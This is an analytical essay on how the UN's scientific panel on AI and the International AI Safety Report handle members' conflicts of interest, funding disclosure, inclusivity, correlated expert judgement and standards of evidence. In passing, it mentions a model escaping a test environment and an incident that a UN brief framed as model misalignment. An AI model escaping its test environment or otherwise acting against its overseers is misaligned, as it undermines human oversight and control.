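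Listing affiliations is a useful minimum. Readers can see that a reviewer works for Meta, for example, but not whether a professor owns shares in an AI company, advises one, or runs experiments on computing time that one donated. A writer listed as "independent" has no employer to name but may still have funders. Nothing suggests that any of the writers has a serious conflict of interest, but readers have to take that on trust.

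A declaration form for this field would need to include some questions that climate scientists are rarely asked. Researchers may depend on a company for free computing credits or early access to an unreleased model, and the company can withdraw either. Former employees may hold equity whose value depends on how dangerous the public thinks the product is. They may also have signed agreements not to criticise the company. In May 2024, it emerged that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign such agreements or risk losing equity they had already earned. The company then released them from the agreements. Anyone still bound by a similar agreement could not write freely about that employer.

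### What the UN Panel discloses

The duty of UN Panel members to declare their interests became firmer during the negotiations. In an earlier draft of the resolution, the United Nations (2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose "all actual, potential and perceived conflicts of interest". In the final text, the UN General Assembly requires disclosure at nomination and throughout a member's term, but it dropped the words "actual, potential and perceived", so a member could argue that an interest which only looks like a conflict need not be declared. The resolution also has no rules on who reviews declarations, whether they are published or when a member must withdraw.

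Someone presumably read them before the appointments. The Inquirer reports that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. An American diplomat complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. Her government opposed the UN Panel itself, but outsiders have no evidence to rebut her complaint about the selection.

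The preliminary report's page on scientific independence relies mainly on each member's promise not to seek or accept instructions from any government or other source. Members make this promise as UN "experts on mission", a legal status for people who work for the UN without being on its staff. UN regulations on conduct and accountability also apply to them. The promise rules out taking orders from an employer, but it does little about a scientist who, without being told to, finds her own company's safety tests more convincing than a rival's.

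#### Funding

The UN Panel was likely from the start to rely on donors. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General, António Guterres, to support it "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to contribute. When a journalist pointed out that the UN was running out of money, Guterres answered that there would be many ways to find funding, according to a UN transcript.

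The preliminary report lists four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's philanthropic organisation. The resolution calls for voluntary contributions to be made public, and a list of names arguably satisfies it. Tucker and colleagues object that the list doesn't give amounts or conditions, or distinguish money from contributions in kind. Without these details, readers can't tell whether a donor paid for a few flights, which gives it little leverage, or covers half the budget and could threaten the next report by leaving. The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions, but it regularly publishes how much each government has paid.

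A donor list that gives only Spain's name leaves out its other involvement with the UN Panel. Spain was one of the two countries that led the negotiations on the resolution, and it offered to host the first meeting in person. This may simply be generosity towards a project that Spain helped to create, but a reader still can't tell how far the Panel depends on Spain.

#### Members' ties

Oweke counts four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI who work at large American technology companies. Based on the panel's published biographies, they appear to be Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce. No member's biography lists OpenAI or Anthropic as an employer.

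Many members besides those four also have commercial ties. Román Orús co-founded Multiverse Computing and is its chief scientific officer, and at least four other members founded, co-founded or run smaller firms. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian state-owned bank that develops its own AI models. The General Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2. Ukraine abstained because of what its representative called a potential conflict of interest in Neznamov's case. The members' biographies are a few lines long and do not mention shareholdings.

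Salesforce's chief scientist sits on the UN Panel, and the ITU supplies two of the Panel's nine rapporteurs. Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, also co-chairs a separate commission on AI that the ITU convened in July 2026, whose members include the heads of Amazon and Nvidia, according to Common Dreams' *UN Creates 'AI for Good' Commission*. No evidence suggests that anyone has exploited this connection, but a declaration of interests should include such ties, which short biographies leave out.

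Conflicts of interest are harder to judge when the money is philanthropic. When Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025, its donors included Jaan Tallinn, who had led Anthropic's first large funding round, and Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. In 2015 the Omidyar Network invested in Rappler, the news site that Maria Ressa co-founded, and in 2018 it gave its stake to Rappler's managers. Ressa's tie to the Omidyar Network would probably be too old to count under WHO's four-year limit. Bengio's ties to his donors are recent, but it is unclear how they would influence him. Donors who fear catastrophic AI might favour a researcher who shares that fear, while investors in Anthropic might prefer that he judge the company leniently.

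In September 2026, the British news outlet Byline Times published *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026), which alleged that the UN Panel has close ties to donors who financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies the Panel has assessed. In the reported acknowledgement of "conflicts", UN officials may have conceded that some interests threatened the members' impartiality, or they may only have confirmed that members had declared interests, as the resolution requires. If the UN had published the declarations in February, readers could have judged the interests for themselves, and the investigation would have revealed much less that was new.

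#### What the critics propose

Tucker and colleagues want the UN to publish every member's full declaration of interests and the amount and conditions of each donation. They also propose a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when members must withdraw and attention to balance in each part's drafting team. Donors would pay into a common pool, so that nobody could link a government's money to a particular report. They also want a firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat, because the UN office that coordinates it has its own policy mandate.

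They assign the measures on interests and funding to governments and the UN Secretariat. This is right for the pool and the firewall, but nothing in the resolution stops the 40 members from posting their own declarations.

One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, belonged to the UN advisory body that proposed the scientific panel, which gives her both inside knowledge and a stake in how the idea turns out. The article discloses her membership and the group's grants from the EU and the Wallenberg Foundation, and the editors add that their site has received money from the Omidyar Network. Readers can quickly take these interests into account.

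Three months later, the dispute had moved on to substance. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the thematic brief on the Hugging Face incident treated a failure of corporate oversight as a technical fault in the model. They list the UN Panel's "structural opacity" among their four main complaints. That framing of the incident would suit AI companies, since it draws attention away from liability. However, many safety researchers with no stake in any company hold the same view, so the framing alone is poor evidence of influence. Published declarations of interest would at least have allowed the critics to check whether the brief's drafters had anything to gain.

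### Whether disclosure is enough

Disclosure is meant to let readers discount biased advice. Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested this in *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005) with about 150 participants, in a game about the value of coins in jars. Estimators saw each jar briefly from a distance and earned more the closer they came to the true value. Advisers got a better look and sent the estimators a suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate, and others when the estimator guessed high. Only half of the estimators advised by the second group learned about this conflict of interest.

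| Condition | Average advice | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict of interest | About $16.50 | About $14 |
| Conflict, not disclosed | About $20 | About $17 |
| Conflict, disclosed | About $24 | About $18 |

Disclosing the conflict of interest made the advice worse. It raised the average suggestion by about $4, but estimators who knew of the conflict discounted the advice by only about $3 more than those who did not. These estimators were less accurate and earned less money, while their advisers earned more. Cain and his colleagues suggest that some advisers exaggerated to offset the discount they expected. Others may have felt freer to exaggerate because they had given fair warning.

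Later results are mixed. The same three researchers found the effect again in *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011), which included experiments on house prices. Huseyn Ismayilov and Jan Potters used a different game and found no such effect in *Disclosing Advisor's Interests Neither Hurts nor Helps* (2013). In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest. When advisers knew they would have to disclose it, more of them turned it down, and the advice improved.

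The study closest to scientific assessment is *Effect of Revealing Authors' Conflicts of Interests in Peer Review* (2019), conducted at the medical journal *Annals of Emergency Medicine*. Leslie John and colleagues randomly chose which reviewers would see authors' declarations of interest. Over 800 reviewers wrote about 3,000 reviews of nearly 1,500 manuscripts. Reviewers who saw the declarations gave practically the same quality scores as those who did not, even when authors had declared conflicts. If trained reviewers do not adjust for declared interests, busy ministers probably won't either.

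A panel differs from the coin game in ways that should reduce bias. Its members have reputations to lose, they write for colleagues who know the subject and can contradict them, and none of them earns a bonus for writing a particular sentence. The 2005 experiment therefore does not show that publishing declarations would make the UN Panel's reports more biased. Together, the studies suggest that a declaration does little good if readers only bear it in mind. It is more useful before the work begins, because an expert who expects her shareholding to be published may sell it, and a committee that knows about it can give the chapter to someone else.

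### Knowledge inside the companies

The simplest way to avoid these problems would be to exclude anyone with a tie to an AI company. The main objection is that those companies hold much of the knowledge about frontier systems. Only their staff see a model throughout its training, and they often learn of a failure months before anyone publishes it. According to Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson in *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), around 70% of people who completed a doctorate in AI in 2020 took a job in industry, compared with 21% in 2004. Banning employees would not remove the companies' influence either. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among AI faculty at four leading North American universities, more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

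This objection supports hearing from particular people more than it supports reserving seats for the industry. The NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Engaged, But Not Married Yet* includes the argument that existing governance frameworks wrongly assume the private sector is unified. A Salesforce scientist knows a lot about business software but has no special knowledge of what OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. The four company employees on the UN Panel are full members for three years, whether or not their work has given them firsthand knowledge of the question being considered.

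Bodies that want company knowledge without company influence have roughly three options:

- **Disclosure** keeps every expert in the room and costs almost nothing. On the evidence above, it is weak protection unless somebody acts on what members declare.
- **Withdrawal** works well at the EMA, whose experts usually judge one company's drug at a time, so a member can leave for that item and come back for the next. An assessment of frontier AI covers the whole industry. A Google DeepMind employee who withdrew from every topic that affects Google or its competitors would have little left to do.
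- **A non-voting role** separates giving information from judging it. IARC, the cancer agency whose observers came up earlier, also admits "invited specialists", who have critical knowledge and a conflict of interest. They join the discussion but may not draft text on the cancer data or take part in the evaluation. The EMA can hear conflicted experts as witnesses in a similar way.

The non-voting role fits AI best. The Safety Report already does something similar by asking companies to comment on drafts but leaving the decisions to its writers. Members of the UN Panel could agree not to draft or decide on passages about their own employer or its direct rivals, and could invite staff from the companies concerned as witnesses. A witness would still have considerable influence if nobody else had seen the data, so the members should publish what the witness told them and look for a second source.

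The EU can keep company employees off its panel entirely and still get information from developers, because the AI Office has legal power to demand it and panel members can suggest what to ask. The UN Panel and the Safety Report have no such power. They depend on what companies choose to publish or tell them, so they would lose much more information under a complete ban.

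## Inclusivity: whose expertise counts and how much influence it has

A panel can miss a problem that none of its members has encountered, even if it discloses every source and every shareholding. Inclusivity is meant to reduce that risk by bringing in experts who differ in views, disciplines and backgrounds, and giving them real influence. A group can be varied in one of these respects and uniform in another. If a draft said "AI translation widens access to health care", a linguist might ask how the quality of the translations was measured, and an economist might ask who pays for them. A colleague who doubts the technology might ask whether the benefits outlast the trial, and one from Ethiopia might ask whether the tool works in Tigrinya, which has between seven and nine million speakers. A nurse who has given a patient a wrong translation knows how the tool fails on a ward. The Independent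 International Scientific Panel on AI cites a study in which machine translation into Tigrinya turned intravenous antibiotics into "intravenous insecticides".

These people also need some power over the text. Whoever writes the first draft decides what it covers and how cautiously it is worded, and a commenter can only ask the writer to change it. Before the UN settled the design of its panel, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) included a proposal for an intermediate role, an advisory council that could amend the wording by a two-thirds majority. Neither AI body has anything similar, so people who aren't members or writers can only comment.

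### What paragraph 5 requires

Under paragraph 5 of the 2024 rules, the UK government wants the process to be "inclusive of experts across a breadth of views". This makes breadth of views a requirement, but the process only has to seek "a diversity of backgrounds", and only "where relevant". The rules do not specify who decides when it is relevant, but it is presumably the Chair, who appoints the writers. Paragraph 18, which covers those appointments, mentions "a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise" without limiting it to where it is relevant.

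A Chair who selects for breadth of views has to know in advance which views exist. Recruiting people from unfamiliar backgrounds is one of the few ways to find objections that nobody in the room has thought of. There is still a case for putting views first, since people of thirty nationalities may share one opinion. Both paragraphs also cover only experts or people with expertise, so the nurse would be included only if she had published something.

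### Who writes the Safety Report and who comments on it

Bengio and colleagues report that more than 100 experts contributed to the 2026 edition, and they list an affiliation for each of the 33 writers. The breakdown below groups the writers by where those institutions are based.

| Base of the writer's institution | Writers |
|---|---|
| United States | 11 |
| United Kingdom | 11 |
| Canada | 2 |
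| France | 2 |
| Germany | 2 |
| China | 1 |
| Netherlands | 1 |
| Independent, or base unclear | 3 |

The count is approximate because some of the smaller research organisations have staff in several countries, and it doesn't show where the writers grew up. Even so, of the 30 writers with a clear base, only Kwan Yee Ng, of Concordia AI in Beijing, works for an institution outside Europe and North America.

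The other roles are more international, especially those further from the drafting. Four of the 24 senior advisers work at universities in Brazil, Chile or China. Of the 29 countries with a nominee on the Expert Advisory Panel, 17 are in Africa, Asia or Latin America, if Türkiye counts as Asian. The companies that reviewed the draft include Digital Umuganda from Rwanda and Qhala from Kenya. According to the UK government, the nominees are also meant to "share and promote" the findings in their own countries. Governments may accept a report more readily if one of their own scientists presents it, but this is a different benefit from having that scientist improve it.

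The range of views among the writers and senior advisers is much better. Sayash Kapoor, a writer, and Arvind Narayanan, a senior adviser, have argued that AI is a "normal technology" that will spread through the economy over decades. Tom Davidson, another writer, has modelled how AI could speed up its own development within a few years. Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, both senior advisers, have warned for years that people could lose control of advanced AI. The Chair has therefore met the stronger requirement in paragraph 5, to include a range of views, but has done less to meet the weaker one.

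Pouget and colleagues had already described the first cycle as "not wholly inclusive", with only a few dozen countries involved, most of them rich. Few countries have many specialists in frontier AI, the subject being assessed, which explains why countries such as Bolivia have no writer. A shortage of specialists does not explain why China has only one, since American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, as the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes.

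People who have experienced the harms are harder to find in any role. The 2026 edition covers non-consensual intimate imagery and the effects of AI on jobs, but the civil society reviewers include no trade union and no group that represents victims of such imagery. Most are research institutes, think tanks and policy groups. Some of these have certainly interviewed victims and workers, so their knowledge may have reached the writers secondhand.

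### How the UN chose its 40 members

The UN began with an open competition, described in its *Open Call for Candidates*. Applicants had until 31 October 2025 to submit a form and a CV of up to three pages, in English. They could come from AI research, fields that apply AI (such as health, agriculture or engineering), or related fields such as ethics, law and economic impact. UN employees could not apply, and the post is unpaid.

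More than 2,600 people applied for the panel's 40 seats, about 65 for each. According to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*, specialists at the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN's digital office reviewed the candidates, assessing merit first. From those with outstanding expertise, the UN then compiled a list balanced by discipline, region, gender and level of development, with "due consideration" for government nominees (United Nations). The Secretary-General presented the 40 names in early February 2026 (Lennon, 2026, *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres*).

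Given the order of these steps and 65 applicants per seat, the selectors could almost certainly balance the list without the weak appointments that people often fear from quotas. The conditions of the call probably excluded more people than the balancing did. Three years of unpaid work in English suits a professor or company scientist who still receives a salary, but not someone who runs a small clinic. The UN General Assembly encouraged donors to pay for travel from developing countries, but travel funding does not replace lost earnings.

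The resulting panel has 19 women and 21 men from all five UN regions. Secretary-General António Guterres said their fields include machine learning, data governance, public health, cybersecurity, childhood development and human rights, according to a United Nations transcript. Most members, however, are computer scientists or engineers. Exceptions include the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, the physicist Melahat Bilge Demirköz and Sonia Livingstone, a social psychologist who studies children's lives online.

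Membership is more geographically balanced by nationality than by place of work. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, but the resolution sets no limit by country of residence. China, Germany and the United States have two nationals each. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute found that more than half of the members live in Europe or North America, including nine in the United States and four in the United Kingdom. For example, Adji Bousso Dieng counts for Senegal and Aleksandra Korolova for Latvia, but both teach at Princeton. In Envoy's *The Illusion of Inclusion*, a former employee of the UN's nuclear agency similarly complains that most members were educated and made their careers in the West, a pattern the writer had also seen among the agency's senior officials from developing countries.

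Such members still represent people. A Senegalese scientist in New Jersey may understand both places better than her colleagues understand either. But she does not have to run a laboratory on an unreliable power supply. Members such as Joyce Nakatumba-Nabende of Makerere University in Uganda are more likely to know what that involves. Even on the stricter measure, the UN Panel is far more international than the Safety Report's writing group.

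All 40 members are also formally responsible for drafting, because the UN General Assembly requires them to commit to "meeting, drafting and reviewing". The preliminary report credits the whole panel, so outsiders cannot tell how evenly the members shared the work. A professor with assistants and a light teaching load could attend many more of the 60-odd online meetings than a colleague with neither, and those who attend usually decide the wording.

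### Why 40 experts may be worth only three

People affected by a technology have some claim to be heard, whether or not including them makes the findings more accurate. A separate argument for inclusivity is that a varied group is more often right, and simple mathematics shows when this is true.

Suppose experts estimate the percentage of office tasks that AI agents will handle in 2030, and each is typically wrong by 10 percentage points. If their errors are unrelated, much of the error cancels out when the estimates are averaged, and the average of 40 experts is typically wrong by only 10/√40, or 1.6 points. But people who studied in the same departments and read the same papers tend to be wrong in the same direction.

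Let *r* be the correlation between the errors of any two experts. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. If each expert's error has variance *s*² (the square of the typical error), the average of *n* experts has an error with variance *s*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent experts has variance *s*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

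*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

Robert Clemen and Robert Winkler examined this limit in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985). For the example above, the formula gives these results.

| Experts | Correlation of errors | Equivalent independent experts | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 40 | 1.6 points |
| 40 | 0.1 | 8.2 | 3.5 points |
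| 40 | 0.3 | 3.1 | 5.6 points |
| 80 | 0.3 | 3.2 | 5.6 points |

When panelists' errors have a correlation of 0.3, doubling the panel adds almost nothing, and a panel of any size is worth at most 1/0.3, or 3.3, independent experts. Reducing the correlation to 0.1 more than doubles the value of the same 40 seats. A chair with one seat to fill should therefore prefer a competent person whose mistakes differ from the other panelists' to an excellent one who shares them.

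No known study has measured this correlation among AI experts, so 0.3 is only an illustration. The formula also assumes that all the experts are equally accurate, but a new member whose errors are independent and very large can make a simple average worse. Agreement itself is not a problem, since experts who agree because they are right have no shared error. Shared errors can also come from the evidence. If all 40 members rely on the same company's test results, that company's mistakes will affect all their judgments, regardless of where they live.

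Members of real panels also argue instead of averaging their judgments. One member with a good objection can correct the other 39, as Longino's account of criticism would suggest. But discussion can also make members' errors more alike, if someone confident persuades the others with a bad argument.

### Agreement between the two bodies

When the Safety Report and the UN Panel reach the same conclusion, this is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations, because Bengio, Ludermir and Schölkopf are involved in both. Balaraman Ravindran, India's nominee to the Expert Advisory Panel for the 2025 edition of the Safety Report, is also now a member of the UN Panel, and Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's nominee, now coordinates the UN Panel's secretariat.

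The two reports also share some evidence. The preliminary UN report by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites the 2026 Safety Report for its statement of the evidence dilemma and for the finding that existing instruments for governing AI are fragmented. Although both reports make these claims, the claims come from a single assessment.

By the formula, the shared members are probably the smaller part of the problem. If the correlation is 0.3 between any two of the 40 UN members and 33 Safety Report writers, within a body or across bodies, the 73 people together are equivalent to 3.2 independent experts, compared with 3.1 for the UN members alone. The writers add almost nothing, even though none of them sits on the UN Panel. If the correlation were only 0.1 across the two bodies but still 0.3 within each, the average of their two answers would be equivalent to about 4.8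 independent experts.

A second assessment is therefore most useful when its authors come from a different research community, and replacing three people would not achieve that. The UN Panel recruits more widely, so its agreement with the Safety Report is some evidence that their shared conclusions are right. That evidence is probably stronger on languages or children's rights, where the Panel has its own specialists, than on the behaviour of frontier models, where both groups read the same few laboratories' results.

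### How membership shapes the questions

The people who take part in an assessment also decide what it covers. Bengio narrowed the 2026 edition to emerging risks, leaving out bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. His reasons were the high uncertainty about frontier risks and the broader work of others such as the UN Panel. Bengio and colleagues also cite the Bletchley summit declaration, in which governments singled out frontier risks but also recognised concerns about human rights, fairness and privacy.

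These are sensible reasons, and a report on everything would be late and shallow. But the second reason depends on the other body covering what this one leaves out. When the 2026 edition appeared on 3 February, the UN Panel had no members yet, so nobody could promise that it would cover copyright.

A different group might well have chosen a different scope. In his foreword to the 2026 edition, Ashwini Vaishnaw, the Indian minister responsible for electronics and information technology, ties AI safety in the Global South to inclusion and fair access to computing power and data. Pouget and colleagues warned in 2024 that a narrow scope could frustrate countries whose main fear is missing out on the technology, including low-income countries but also China and France. They also warned that a wide scope would slow the work and might lead the UK and the US to worry that the discussion of risk was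 being diluted. They recommended a broad report from the UN and a separate, narrow annual report on advanced AI, which is roughly the division that has emerged.

Members of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also had to choose which opportunities and risks to focus on. The Panel describes its preliminary report as focused on "some of the most pressing" ones. According to Tucker and colleagues, this choice mirrors the research of prominent members.

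The text only partly supports this. Four of the eight headline findings are about distribution: how few actors train frontier models, how unevenly the inputs and benefits are spread, who can influence development, and what countries need before AI is useful to them. The reference list includes work by at least seven members, including Bengio and Schölkopf but also Livingstone on children's rights, Rita Orji on persuasive technology and Coeckelbergh on authoritarianism. The Tigrinya example appears in a report whose authors include several specialists in African languages. A passage on open models lists GigaChat, made by the Russian bank that employs one member, among many models from other countries.

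So membership does seem to have shaped the content, though in more directions than the critics suggest. Varied panels are normally useful in this way, because people raise what they know. The problem is that when no member advocates for a subject, its absence looks like a judgement that it is unimportant. The members list environmental effects and the global supply chain of AI as gaps in the evidence, and they plan a thematic brief on the environment. If they published the topics they had considered and set aside, readers could tell deliberate omissions from oversights.

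### When one qualified expert disagrees with everyone

Including a wide range of views can lead to false balance, which means giving two positions similar space when the evidence for them is very unequal. *Balance as Bias* (Maxwell Boykoff and Jules Boykoff, 2004) examined 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that it is entirely natural, although climate scientists were by then far from evenly divided.

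Reporting how many experts take each side does not fully solve this. In experiments for *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* (2016), Derek Koehler told participants how many economists took each side of a question. Participants who also read a comment from each side were worse than the others at distinguishing questions on which economists largely agreed from those on which they were split.

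A chair can create the same distortion when choosing the writers. If there are five views and each gets one seat, a view held by 2% of the field gets 20% of the votes. Paragraph 8 of the 2024 rules, on reporting agreement and disagreement, offers some protection, but it does not call for any indication of how many experts are on each side.

The difficult case is a dissenter who is as well qualified as her colleagues. Suppose that 39 members of a panel of 40 agree on an estimate and that their errors correlate at 0.3. The remaining member is as accurate as each of them, but she comes from another discipline and her errors are unrelated to theirs. The most accurate combined estimate weights the group's average and her estimate in inverse proportion to their variances, which gives her 24% of the weight. Counting each member equally would give her 2.5%, which is far too little, and presenting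 the two views as equal would give her 50%, which is far too much. Her share depends heavily on her competence. If her typical error is twice as large as a colleague's, it falls to 7%.

No panel can calculate such weights in practice, but its members can find out why she disagrees. If, for example, she is the only one who has run the relevant kind of experiment, or she has found a flaw in a measurement that everyone else relies on, the others should answer her, and express less confidence in the finding if they can't. If they have already answered her and she merely repeats herself, the report need only record that one member out of 40 disagrees, and why.

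Experts are divided on many questions about AI, and on those questions false consensus is a greater danger than false balance. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A panel that treated either the worried or the unworried as a fringe would misrepresent the field. On narrower factual questions, such as whether a model completed a given task in a test, experts may not seriously disagree, and inventing disagreement for the sake of breadth would mislead readers.

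### Knowledge held outside universities

The most developed rules for including non-scientists come from the field of biodiversity. The Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services (IPBES), which governments founded in 2012, is structured much like the IPCC, but Pouget and colleagues describe it as more flexible and more open to diverse input. For example, a fishing community that has watched the same reef for generations may know of changes that no scientist has recorded.

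In 2017, the member governments of IPBES adopted a formal approach to indigenous and local knowledge. Communities help define the questions before the authors begin. The authors then collect the communities' knowledge from publications, other records and workshops with their members. Community members comment on the drafts, and IPBES reports the results back to them in a form they can use. The authors are expected to respect the principle of free, prior and informed consent, so a community can refuse to share what it knows. IPBES also distinguishes between the people who hold such knowledge and outside scholars who study it, so an anthropologist who has written about a fishing community does not take the place of someone from it.

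Including indigenous and local knowledge has affected IPBES's findings. For its 2019 global assessment, IPBES looked at indicators that indigenous peoples and local communities had developed, and reported that 72% of these indicators showed nature deteriorating. It also found that nature was generally declining less rapidly on indigenous peoples' land than elsewhere. Without the communities' own observations, IPBES would have had less evidence for the first finding and might not have looked for it.

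The approach still leaves most of the writing to academics. Workshops reach a few dozen people who can travel and may not represent their neighbours. Knowledge about one river can also lose much of its meaning when an author summarises it in a statement about a whole continent.

For AI, the people with comparable knowledge include nurses and teachers who use the tools, workers who label training data or remove violent content, and victims of fake intimate images. Unlike the fishing community's knowledge, theirs is poor evidence of how common a problem is. A nurse who has used a translation tool for a year can give good evidence that it fails and of what the failure does to a patient, but she cannot know how often it fails in other hospitals. Assessors would therefore gain most from talking to her early, while they are still deciding which failures to look for in the literature.

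Neither AI body has a comparable procedure. One of the Safety Report's civil society reviewers, Old Ways New, is an Indigenous-led Australian consultancy, but it reviewed a consolidated draft, after the scope was fixed. The UN Panel's members have announced "structured consultations" and closer contact with the scientific community, a description that would not cover the nurse. They also plan a thematic brief on child safety, and could hold a low-cost workshop with parents, teachers and teenagers, in several languages, before they settle its outline.

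## Evidence: which sources are admitted and how they are weighed

A nurse who reports that a translation tool has failed gives assessors a problem to investigate, but they still have to find out how often such tools fail and whose figures to believe. Three principles in the UK government's 2024 rules address this. Writers should evaluate relevant evidence impartially (paragraph 6), cite only high-quality sources, whether peer reviewed or not (paragraph 9), and acknowledge the limits of what they cite (paragraph 10).

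These principles can conflict. Suppose only one company has tested whether its newest model can plan a cyberattack, and it has published two paragraphs about the test. Paragraph 6 favours including the result because it is clearly relevant, but paragraph 9 excludes it because two paragraphs are not a high-quality source. As a compromise, paragraph 10 suggests citing the result and explaining how little the company disclosed. Most writers would probably do this, but it requires a rather loose reading of "only" in paragraph 9.

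### What "high-quality" means

The rules contain no test for quality, but the interim edition of May 2024 includes a partial one. It lists signs of a good source: the work makes an original contribution, represents earlier research accurately, discusses objections in good faith, explains its methods and acknowledges their limits, and has influenced other scientists. The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has no such list.

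The interim list is useful, but it suits academic papers best. An engineer's account of how a model escaped from a test environment may be excellent evidence even if it doesn't engage with any literature. The last sign is also risky, because writers who favour work their colleagues already admire will tend to repeat their colleagues' mistakes.

A larger difficulty is that a source can be good evidence for one claim and bad evidence for another. Members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cite the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to show that developers set their own risk thresholds. The frameworks are good evidence for this because the companies know what thresholds they have set. The members also write that AI developers "are reportedly using AI to generate 75% of their new code". For this they cite a blog post by Google's chief executive, which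 is adequate evidence of what Google claims about itself but no evidence about other developers. Assessors therefore have to judge each source against the claim it is meant to support.

### The Himalayan glaciers

The IPCC's 2007 claim that the Himalayan glaciers would very likely disappear by 2035 shows how speculation can enter an assessment when nobody checks where a source got its claim. The chapter on Asia cited a 2005 report by the environmental organisation WWF. WWF had taken the date from a 1999 article in *New Scientist*, whose reporter had interviewed the Indian glaciologist Syed Hasnain, who later called the date speculation.

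The authors added that the glaciers' area would shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. In *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation* (2010), Graham Cogley and colleagues traced these figures to a Russian glaciologist's 1996 estimate, which covered all the world's glaciers outside the polar regions and gave the date as 2350. The Himalayan glaciers cover about 33,000 square kilometres. Someone had apparently turned 2350 into 2035 and applied a global figure to one mountain range.

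Reviewers came close to catching the error. One doubted that the claim held for the large Karakoram glaciers and suggested papers, which the authors said they could not obtain. Another pointed out that glaciers could not both disappear and keep a fifth of their area. The Japanese government asked how certain the statement was. In response to any of these comments, the authors could have checked the WWF report and traced the claim to a magazine interview. The IPCC admitted the mistake in January 2010.

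Before the InterAcademy Council's 2010 review, the IPCC already required authors to critically assess the quality of grey literature, meaning reports and other sources that have not passed a journal's peer review, and to keep copies for reviewers. The Council found that authors did not always comply. It did not propose a ban on grey literature, partly because the IPCC could not have worked without such sources. Much of what governments and industries know about energy or farming never appears in a journal. In the 2001 assessment, peer-reviewed journal articles made up 84% of references in the report on physical science, but only 59% in the report on impacts and 36% in the one on limiting warming.

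The Council asked for more specific guidance, a list of unacceptable types of source, and a flag on every grey source in the published text. The IPCC adopted most of this. Its revised procedures give authors extra responsibility for checking the quality of grey literature. Under these procedures, newspapers and magazines are generally not valid sources of scientific information, and authors may not use blogs, social media or broadcasts. In 2011 the IPCC also adopted a procedure for handling reported errors. However, its later reference lists do not flag grey sources, so readers still have to identify them themselves.

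### What the UN Panel cites

A ban on grey literature would be even less practical for AI. Pouget and colleagues observe that researchers often publish important work outside peer review because the field moves so fast. The table shows two counts from the reference list of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The first covers every fifth reference in the list of 386. The second covers references 10 to 37, which mainly support the early passages on AI capabilities, how to measure them, and how developers manage the risks.

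| Type of source, as cited | Every fifth reference | References 10 to 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal articles | 23 | 1 |
| Conference and workshop papers | 9 | 4 |
| Preprints and working papers | 17 | 9 |
| Company documents | 3 | 7 |
| Governments, international bodies, non-profits, universities | 20 | 7 |
| News reports | 3 | 0 |
| Books and book chapters | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 77 | 28 |

Some placements are debatable, and several preprints have probably since appeared in journals, but the difference between the columns is too large for that to matter much. Across the whole report, about 40% of the sampled sources are journal articles or conference papers, which in computer science are usually peer reviewed, compared with 18% for frontier capabilities. Companies published a quarter of the sources in the second column, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic led the work behind two of the preprints.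 The 2026 Safety Report appears twice among the 28 entries.

These counts are little help in judging whether a particular claim is sound, which requires following its reference. The UN Panel's section on health describes an AI assistant that "demonstrated 93% diagnostic accuracy on first-line patient triage", against 85% for a comparable foreign product. The section cites a trade-magazine article, Scientific Computing World's *SberHealth's GigaChat-powered AI health assistant displays high diagnostic accuracy in tests*, which attributes both figures to Sber, the Russian bank behind the product. *GigaChat AI assistant achieves 93% accuracy in medical diagnoses* (Salmon, 2025) reports that the test consisted of 30 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

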